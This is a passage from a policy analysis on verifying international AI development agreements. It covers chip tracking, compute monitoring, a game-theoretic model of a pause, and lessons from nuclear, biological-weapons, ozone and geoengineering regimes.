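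Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In talks on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed much narrower access, with a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

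Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but their theory suggests which AI limits would be easiest to check. Large data centres, like battleships, are big, expensive and slow to build, so a limit on them would be easier to check. A limit on what their chips may compute would be harder to check, like a limit on aircraft, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Inspecting the chips could also expose company secrets, personal data or military plans. A post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a checking scheme that works for traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A state considering sabotage could also use a verified list of data centres to choose targets.

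### Finding the chips

Most verification proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, and come from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining supply records with mandatory reporting, intelligence and surprise inspections.

Public sources reveal much more about who owns the chips than about where they are. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but only 15% of them to a facility. Governments could learn more by requiring owners to report their chips, though smugglers wouldn't comply. If no new chips could escape tracking, governments would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

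That search would have to be very thorough. At the speeds Scher and colleagues calculate, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about 12 days to complete the largest training run that the MIRI treaty permits. A thousand chips is one in 20,000 of the world's total.

Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, and electricity use provides another clue. Both methods work today without the other side's permission. Satellites also helped make the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms possible, after similar talks had failed in 1964.

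Small data centres are harder to find than large ones because they look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, counting only labelled ones. The 16 H100s that the MIRI treaty allows outside monitored facilities use about 20 kilowatts before cooling, which is one five-hundredth of 10 megawatts. A state could also hide a larger site, possibly underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines this possibility, although it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough for frontier training.

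### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors at a declared site can count chips, examine the wiring and look for undeclared equipment. They could start soon after the parties agreed, and Scher and colleagues propose giving them continuous physical access at first. But looking at a chip doesn't show what it is computing, and the host may suspect the inspectors of spying.

Measuring a site's power use reveals fewer secrets, but also much less about compliance. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a cheater could get past an auditor who sees only power measurements. In the worst case on Nvidia A100 chips, the auditor can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the site's declared capacity. Further powers, such as rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, can reduce this to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 H100s,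 that would equal the work of 5,900 chips, enough for a maximum-size training run in about two days.

Hardware that reports its own use could provide much more detail. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme that works roughly like this:

1. Chips or network devices in the host's data centre produce *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them.
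2. The host sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check the data against the commitments, so the host can't substitute an innocent training run for the real one.
4. They test whether the computation followed the rules and release only the result. The host's models stay secret, and so do the other side's tests.

This would remove most of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. They suggest a trusted third-party inspector as one way to avoid it, and the neutral data centre would do a similar job, as long as neither side could hack it or tamper with the devices that send it data.

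Some leading chips already have security features that could support the scheme. Adding new ones would take years, and nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Engineers might design and build suitable network devices in a few months, because these don't need the most advanced factories and both sides can examine them. But Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale are still unknown.

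They conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also thinks states need significant technical progress before they can verify such rules with confidence, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a gap between the mechanisms that are ready and those a multilateral treaty would require. Five years of serious effort starting now would end in 2031. In Plan A's scenario, that is two years after the United States and China reach their agreement, but four years before the pause at the level of top human experts begins.

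### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret site would have none of this hardware, so finding it may depend on employees and spies. American officials discovered most of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

Governments can set up interviews and protect whistleblowers fairly quickly, and they can spy without an agreement. But Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. If each person on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 100 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within the year, but one with 20 people would have only an 18% chance. The chances would be lower in a country that imprisons whistleblowers, and fewer people would have to know about the project if AI systems did more of the research.

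### How much detection is enough

Gan's model of an AI pause offers a way to calculate how good detection has to be. In his example, each of two countries values survival at 1 and control over AI at 4, and each gets half of the control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

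| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | $0.9\times3-0.2=2.5$ |
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | $0.8\times5-0.8=3.2$ |
| Both advance | $0.6\times3-0.8=1.0$ |
| It waits while its rival advances | $0.8\times1-0.2=0.6$ |

Let $m$ be the average number of times per month that monitors would find evidence of a breach, and $w$ the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The chance that monitors miss the breach until it's too late is $e^{-mw}$. If they find it in time, both countries race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

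$$2.5\ge3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m\ge\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Both countries also have to think that monitoring is worth its cost, which is $27m$ for each of them. A mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so

$$27m\le1.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m\le0.0556.$$

The two conditions meet when $0.383/w=0.0556$, which gives the 6.89-month limit mentioned earlier. When the pause starts, $w$ is 12 months and the necessary monitoring takes 0.86 from each country's payoff, leaving 1.64. After 24 months, $w$ has fallen to 5.74 months and the necessary monitoring would take 1.80, leaving 0.70, so both countries would rather race.

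Even weak monitoring can deter cheating. With the minimum needed, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. This is enough because the payoff from successful cheating is only moderately higher than the payoff from honest cooperation. A government that valued dominance more would be harder to deter. Reducing the chance of successful cheating to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

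These results assume that a government can respond as soon as it discovers a breach. If it instead needs two months to restart its own programme, the rival's catch-up time must be at least $6.89+2=8.89$ months. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year, so the agreement can last only 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

The results also depend on how much the follower relies on the leader's ideas. A follower that does more of its own research slows down less when the leader stops, so it can catch up sooner.

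| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 months | never begins |

Nobody has measured this share for China. Gan infers the 81% from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time. If Chinese companies rely much less on American ideas than that, there is little time to detect a breach even if the American lead stays at six months.

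### Whether Plan A could last five years

Gan presents his model as a test of Plan A, and says that monitoring costs, response speed and safety commitments will decide whether the plan passes. In his main example it would fail, because cooperation ends long before the five years are up. Running his equations to the end of the fifth year gives a catch-up time of a little over a month. For the plan to pass, monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of what he assumes, and governments would have to respond almost immediately.

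The example may also be too favorable to Plan A because it freezes AI once it can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts first. In Gan's model, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at that higher level, which would also help a secret project.

However, Gan counts a breach as decisive as soon as the follower passes the paused leader. In one of his simulations, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first after restarting on schedule at month 36. An agreement could therefore survive much slower detection if a country couldn't do anything irreversible with a few months' lead at that level.

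### Whether governments would respond

Detection deters violations only if governments are willing to act on it. NIPP (2026), an American policy institute that publishes work sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms control process. It may keep complying with an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. Ambiguous evidence would make it easier to avoid a confrontation, and unusual power readings at a data centre are more ambiguous evidence of a breach than a missile in a field.

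In Gan's model, a party responds to cheating by restarting development, which makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone. In the main example the victim would still restart, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But when Gan uses the risks from his simulations, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

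A threat to resume a race is less believable the more dangerous the race would be. People who want a pause because they think a race would probably be fatal would therefore need other ways to respond to a breach, such as the sanctions and limited attacks in the MIRI treaty. Those might be more believable, though attacking a nuclear power could itself cause a catastrophe.

### Progress that needs few chips

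Most of these methods work best against large projects, but as algorithms improve, smaller projects can achieve the same results. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a hidden 10-megawatt site could do after four years what would have taken 810 megawatts at the start. Governments could lower the limits on training to compensate, but *How to Catch a GPU* warns that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the threshold falls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that models well below current thresholds can already pose serious risks, and that limits strict enough to cover them would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and commercial work.

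Gan's model doesn't include improvements that other researchers publish during a pause. Treating a threefold yearly improvement as extra computing power makes effective computing power double about every 3.3 months instead of every six. Gan finds that cooperation ends at month 10.9 if the doubling time is three months.

A shortage of chips would slow a hidden project's search for better algorithms, but less than one might hope. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so a project with 1% of the leader's chips would still work at a tenth of the leader's pace. The follower in his main example does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce, yet it catches up within a year, mainly by absorbing what the leader already knows.

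Better security could therefore delay the follower more than tighter chip controls would. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it only to 13.3. This counts against Plan A's policy of making all AI research public.

The MIRI treaty would restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations and chips. But a few researchers improving an algorithm leave much less physical evidence than a large training run, so checking on them would require more access to people and their work. The British wouldn't let inspectors count their stocks of war material, and a government may be at least as reluctant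 to let a rival question its best scientists.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. Their proposals assume that algorithms improve rapidly and that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They still think verification could work, because AI needs computing hardware however good the algorithms are, but it would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They also warn that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to control gaming chips too or limit what they can do. Their scheme deals well with cheating at declared sites, but it relies on intelligence gathering to find undeclared ones.

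Hidden progress is a weaker argument against a short pause than against a long one. Scher and colleagues believe that the treaty they propose would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that advances in AI could weaken it. As long as a dangerous training run needs tens of thousands of chips, a secret project has to hide a large building and its power supply. Once a few hundred chips are enough, the project could fit in an ordinary office, and other governments would probably learn of it only if somebody talked.

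## How controls on earlier technologies arrived

The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for about twenty years after signing a treaty against it, and Western governments learned its true size only from scientists who defected. Nuclear weapons, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away) also let a few actors endanger many. Shared rules on them came at very different speeds and had very different results.

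| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act alone | At first only the United States; nine countries now have the bomb | Any state with good laboratories | Any producer could do harm, but none could end it alone | Dozens of governments, perhaps some companies |
| When the danger became visible | August 1945 | By 1925 | 1974 as a prediction, 1985 as a measurement | Only as a prediction, since nobody has cooled the planet this way |
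| Time until shared rules | 18 years to the partial test ban (1963), nearly 25 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | 47 years to a ban on possession (1972) | 13 years from the prediction, 2 from the measurement (1987) | No treaty of its own |
| Steps or a jump | A failed jump in 1946, then steps | A jump, then little change | A modest treaty, then steps | Scattered, mostly non-binding decisions |
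| Whether the rules worked | They probably slowed the spread of the bomb but didn't prevent the arms race | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | Yes | Too early to say |

The intervals depend heavily on the starting date. People can cite the ozone case to argue that control follows evidence if they count from 1974, or that it follows a crisis if they count from 1985.

### The American nuclear monopoly

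The public first learned of the atomic bomb in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Until then, the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, had worked in secret. The Soviet government already knew about the project because Klaus Fuchs and others who worked on it were passing information to Moscow.

A few insiders tried to plan ahead. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the bomb and start negotiating. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

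In March 1946 a group of experts including J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would never be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's supply of nuclear raw materials and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still run power plants, using fuel that the experts wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs as the last step.

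Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had made the plan harsher. His version removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, promised violators swift punishment and began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States could have learned what it wanted from the survey and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at the start.

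Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that disarmament come before international controls. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

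Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be exposed if the other then stopped cooperating. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given it a list of Soviet targets, and the Soviet Union saw foreign inspectors as a basic threat. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army. Stalin had already committed to building one, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Better drafting would probably have changed little. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest success would have required something like a more accommodating successor to Stalin in 1945, or two sides with roughly equal forces.

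The episode fits poorly with the view that control comes after a crisis if somebody has a plan ready. Hiroshima was a very clear warning, and governments had a detailed proposal within eight months. The shock made leaders consider ideas they would normally have dismissed, but neither superpower was willing to be the more vulnerable one during the transition.

The American nuclear monopoly was also less useful than officials had hoped. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it with war. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that no attack came because American planners didn't know where many of the targets were, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and the public was tired of war. American officials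 were also overconfident about how long the monopoly would last. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, and some officials opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests.

The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test, and surprised most of those officials. Better intelligence might have started a war, because credible news of Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for an attack. This is an uncomfortable precedent for MAIM, which depends on rivals seeing each other's progress clearly. The American monopoly is a weaker precedent for decisive strategic advantage. Four years wasn't long enough to turn a scarce weapon into control of the world, but the owner of a superintelligence could copy software much faster than 1940s factories could make bombs.

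### Nuclear rules in steps

The UN commission that had debated Baruch's plan lasted until 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could already monitor without entering each other's territory. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

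China's nuclear test in October 1964 surprised both superpowers and led them to work together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington policy institute. States signed the treaty in July 1968, and it came into force in 1970. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the bomb away from other countries.

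The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to work towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". To the countries without nuclear weapons, the treaty was multilateral control over them by the nuclear powers.

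It is hard to show that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, because countries chose whether to join. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and no country has built one while under the treaty's inspections. But a country that never wanted nuclear weapons could sign the treaty, and its compliance would not be evidence that the treaty worked.

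CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful attempt, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14%. If those chances stayed the same and each year were independent, the chances over ten years would be

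$$1-(1-0.0665)^{10}\approx50\%, \qquad 1-(1-0.0114)^{10}\approx11\%.$$

The difference is very large, but countries that want the bomb have good reason to hide that, so the comparison may still reflect the intentions of the countries that joined as well as the treaty's effect.

After the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had a complete weapon design and might have been less than a year from a test. Until then, the IAEA had mainly checked that declared sites were not making weapons. It then began the harder job of looking for undeclared sites, and it gained broader powers in 1997. Even so, it largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea withdrew from the treaty three years before its first test. CSIS argues that inspections still made cheating harder and gave other governments evidence on which to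 base sanctions.

### Biological weapons

In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, states agreed not to use biological weapons in war. The protocol let them keep making the weapons, and several did. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons without waiting for other states to do the same. The United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and germs were unpredictable on a battlefield. Nixon also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries might copy.

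The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years later, and came into force in 1975. It forbids developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

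The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A team that included the biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military's plant there.

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk could have served as a warning, but it led to no new rule. Unlike the radiation from Chernobyl, which reached Sweden, the anthrax stayed inside a country whose government controlled the evidence. The admission came thirteen years later. The weapons programme behind the leak was far larger than the small AI projects that worry treaty designers, so other governments can miss even a large programme if its buildings have an innocent use and its staff fear the police.

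In the 1990s states negotiated inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already gives states a legal basis for making suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, and that states need only clarify this, though even that would probably be difficult in the present political climate.

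The convention did some good by establishing that biological weapons are illegitimate, and no government now admits to having them. But it failed to stop the most powerful state it was meant to restrain.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from spray cans and refrigeration would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had yet observed any such damage. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) describes how the chemical industry paid for rival research, hired lobbyists and called the scientists alarmists. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans from 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

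The European Community, home to several large producers, did much less, and growing demand for CFCs in refrigeration and foams soon offset much of the reduction from spray cans. In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and information sharing but required no cuts. Two months later scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone above Antarctica, the "ozone hole".

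The United States and several allies were pressing for binding cuts in CFCs before anyone reported the ozone hole. Besl, in *By Fighting the Ozone Hole, We Accidentally Saved Ourselves*, presents the Montreal Protocol of 1987 more simply, as the world's swift response to the hole's discovery. In 1987 scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs had caused the hole. The discovery probably helped, but a draft, a negotiating forum and a coalition already existed when it came. The Chatham House strategy aims for the same combination.

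The original protocol required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the phase-out. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers.

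About two decades after the Montreal Protocol, every UN member had joined it and the world had phased out more than 99% of its production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*. CFCs also warm the planet, and *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) credits the protocol with delaying climate tipping points.

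The ban on CFCs was easier to enforce because the chemicals end up in the air, where anybody can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. A forbidden AI training run leaves nothing similar for outsiders to measure.

Later steps have been more difficult. The 2016 Kigali Amendment extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but strongly warm the climate. According to Rabe (2026), an American court in 2017 rejected the Obama administration's attempt to limit HFCs by executive action. Individual states then passed their own rules, Congress passed a national law in 2020, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022. Rabe also examines threats to its durability.

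### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, as volcanic eruptions do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for about a year. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year, which dozens of governments could afford. Nobody had built suitable aircraft at the time.

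Emissions cuts suffer from free riders, who leave the work to others. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that geoengineering has the opposite problem, a "free driver". Suppose that cooling costs almost nothing, that nobody can cancel it, and that country $i$ wants an amount $g_i$. Whenever the total is less than some country wants, that country adds the rest. The world therefore gets

$$G=\max(g_1,\dots,g_n).$$

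If five countries want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling, all five get 1.5 degrees, three times what the median country wants. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but it happens because the countries want different climates, not because any of them has misjudged something.

Weitzman's solution is a vote with a high threshold. Let each country lose $a$ for every degree of cooling beyond what it wants and $b$ for every degree it lacks. If a share $f$ of countries want more, a little more cooling does more good than harm when

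$$fb>(1-f)a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, the threshold is 75%. The formula gives a fair decision but doesn't make the country that wants 1.5 degrees accept it.

Stopping the programme would be more dangerous than starting it. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone must keep replacing them. If a large programme stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases remained high, much of the warming it had masked could return within about a decade, an effect researchers call *termination shock*. This risk would give the operator considerable bargaining power, since even rivals who had opposed the programme would want it to continue. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the risk is manageable if several countries keep spare equipment, because they would have months to restart.

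Other governments would probably notice a fleet of aircraft spraying particles year after year. They would find it much harder to tell whether the spraying had caused a particular drought, and that uncertainty could lead to an international crisis after a bad harvest.

Governments have agreed very little about geoengineering in advance, and at the start of 2026 they had no agreed way to authorise or forbid its use. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding decision against most geoengineering in 2010, but the United States isn't a party. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and again in 2024, states failed to agree even on an expert assessment. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023 after Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there. Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans too. Stardust, an American-Israeli company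 developing its own particles, raised $60 million from investors in October 2025 and says governments should decide whether to use the particles.

### Whether one country can lead the others into shared rules

A country or company that limits itself may hope that others will follow and the limit will become a rule. Anthropic took this approach when it promised to admit outside evaluators before its competitors had agreed to.

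In some encouraging cases, a unilateral step by the United States came before a treaty. The American ban on CFC sprays came nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and Nixon renounced biological weapons shortly before the Biological Weapons Convention. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban.

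The order of events doesn't prove that the first move caused the treaty. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. How the first move led to a treaty is clearer in the ozone case. The spray can ban showed that manufacturers could do without CFCs, and American producers that expected more limits at home had reason to want their foreign competitors to face them too. But the ban also led many Americans to think the problem was solved, and Europe continued to do little for years.

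In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration believed it needed to keep testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Dozens of countries made the same promise, but Russia and China didn't, and no treaty resulted.

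Rivals can also match each other's restraint without creating rules. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. This was much faster than negotiating a treaty, but neither side could inspect the other's cuts.

First moves seem to work best when the mover gives up little and others gain little by holding out. Nixon could give up anthrax weapons because the United States still had hydrogen bombs. The Reagan administration thought joining Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests would mean giving up something valuable. A first move is therefore more likely to bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the others do, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by holding out. An AI company would give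 up much less by admitting outside evaluators than by pausing, so admitting them is a more promising first move.

During the Soviet biological weapons programme, some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans had hidden their own biological weapons rather than given them up. A country that disarms without letting anyone check may therefore get a treaty without gaining much trust, and its rival may sign the treaty but secretly keep its weapons, wrongly believing that everyone else is doing the same.

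### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Famous treaties are a poor guide to treaties in general, because people remember the triumphs and the disasters. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to combine all the quantitative evidence on treaties' effects. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies (Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*). Only about 82 reported their results well enough to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

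Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, shipping and security), the researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that nobody will punish them for ignoring the terms.

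Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This weakens the case for expecting an AI agreement to work because countries exchange reports, though reports may still matter as evidence for sanctions, as they did with Iran. Treaties that came out of smaller negotiations also appeared to do better. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, specified comparisons by enforcement and by number of parties in advance, so these patterns are less likely to be a product of trying many comparisons.

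Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this to mean that contact and public attention during negotiations change behaviour more than the law does. But governments may sign after they have begun to change, in which case the measured effect would include change the treaty didn't cause.

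These averages have important weaknesses. To compare very different outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues converted the results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty:

$$Z=\frac{\text{estimated effect}}{\text{standard error}}.$$

Quadrupling the data typically halves the standard error and doubles $Z$, even if the treaty's effect is unchanged. Trade statistics are plentiful, while successful violations of security treaties are rare and secret, so some of the contrast between trade and security treaties may reflect the quality of the data. A universal treaty is also hard to study because no country remains outside it for comparison. Failing to find an effect under those conditions does not show that there was none. The synthesis is a good reason not to assume that a treaty works just because many countries signed it, but it is weak evidence against a particular treaty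 with inspectors and penalties.

As written, MIRI's draft does well by these standards, with its penalties and small Executive Council. But we can't infer from evidence about fines and expulsions whether anyone would carry out the attacks that the draft allows as a last resort.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that AI differs greatly from nuclear technology. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, software is harder to detect than uranium, and there is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

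The warnings are the most convincing of these uses. In one work she reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will reject AI proposals that do the same. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, so a leading AI project shouldn't count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end. Both arguments depend on how governments behave when a rival is ahead, not on AI resembling a bomb, and that behavior has probably changed less than the technology.

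However, Hatz can't show how often the analogy misleads people, because she included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. That leaves out most people who thought the comparison too poor to use. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that the 1940s are a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how officials reasoned and reacted instead of treating the final result as a prediction.

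Some of the differences they listed in 2021 have changed. They described AI as much more open than nuclear technology, but the leading companies now keep important models and research private. They also warned that AI might cause no visible harm before governments had to act. The 2026 break-ins were visible, though far less harmful than the destruction of a city.

For a treaty, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be that extra warheads eventually add little security. A country that can destroy its enemy after suffering a first strike gains little from another thousand, so it can accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If there is none, the leading powers may never reach the stalemate that made the NPT attractive to both superpowers.

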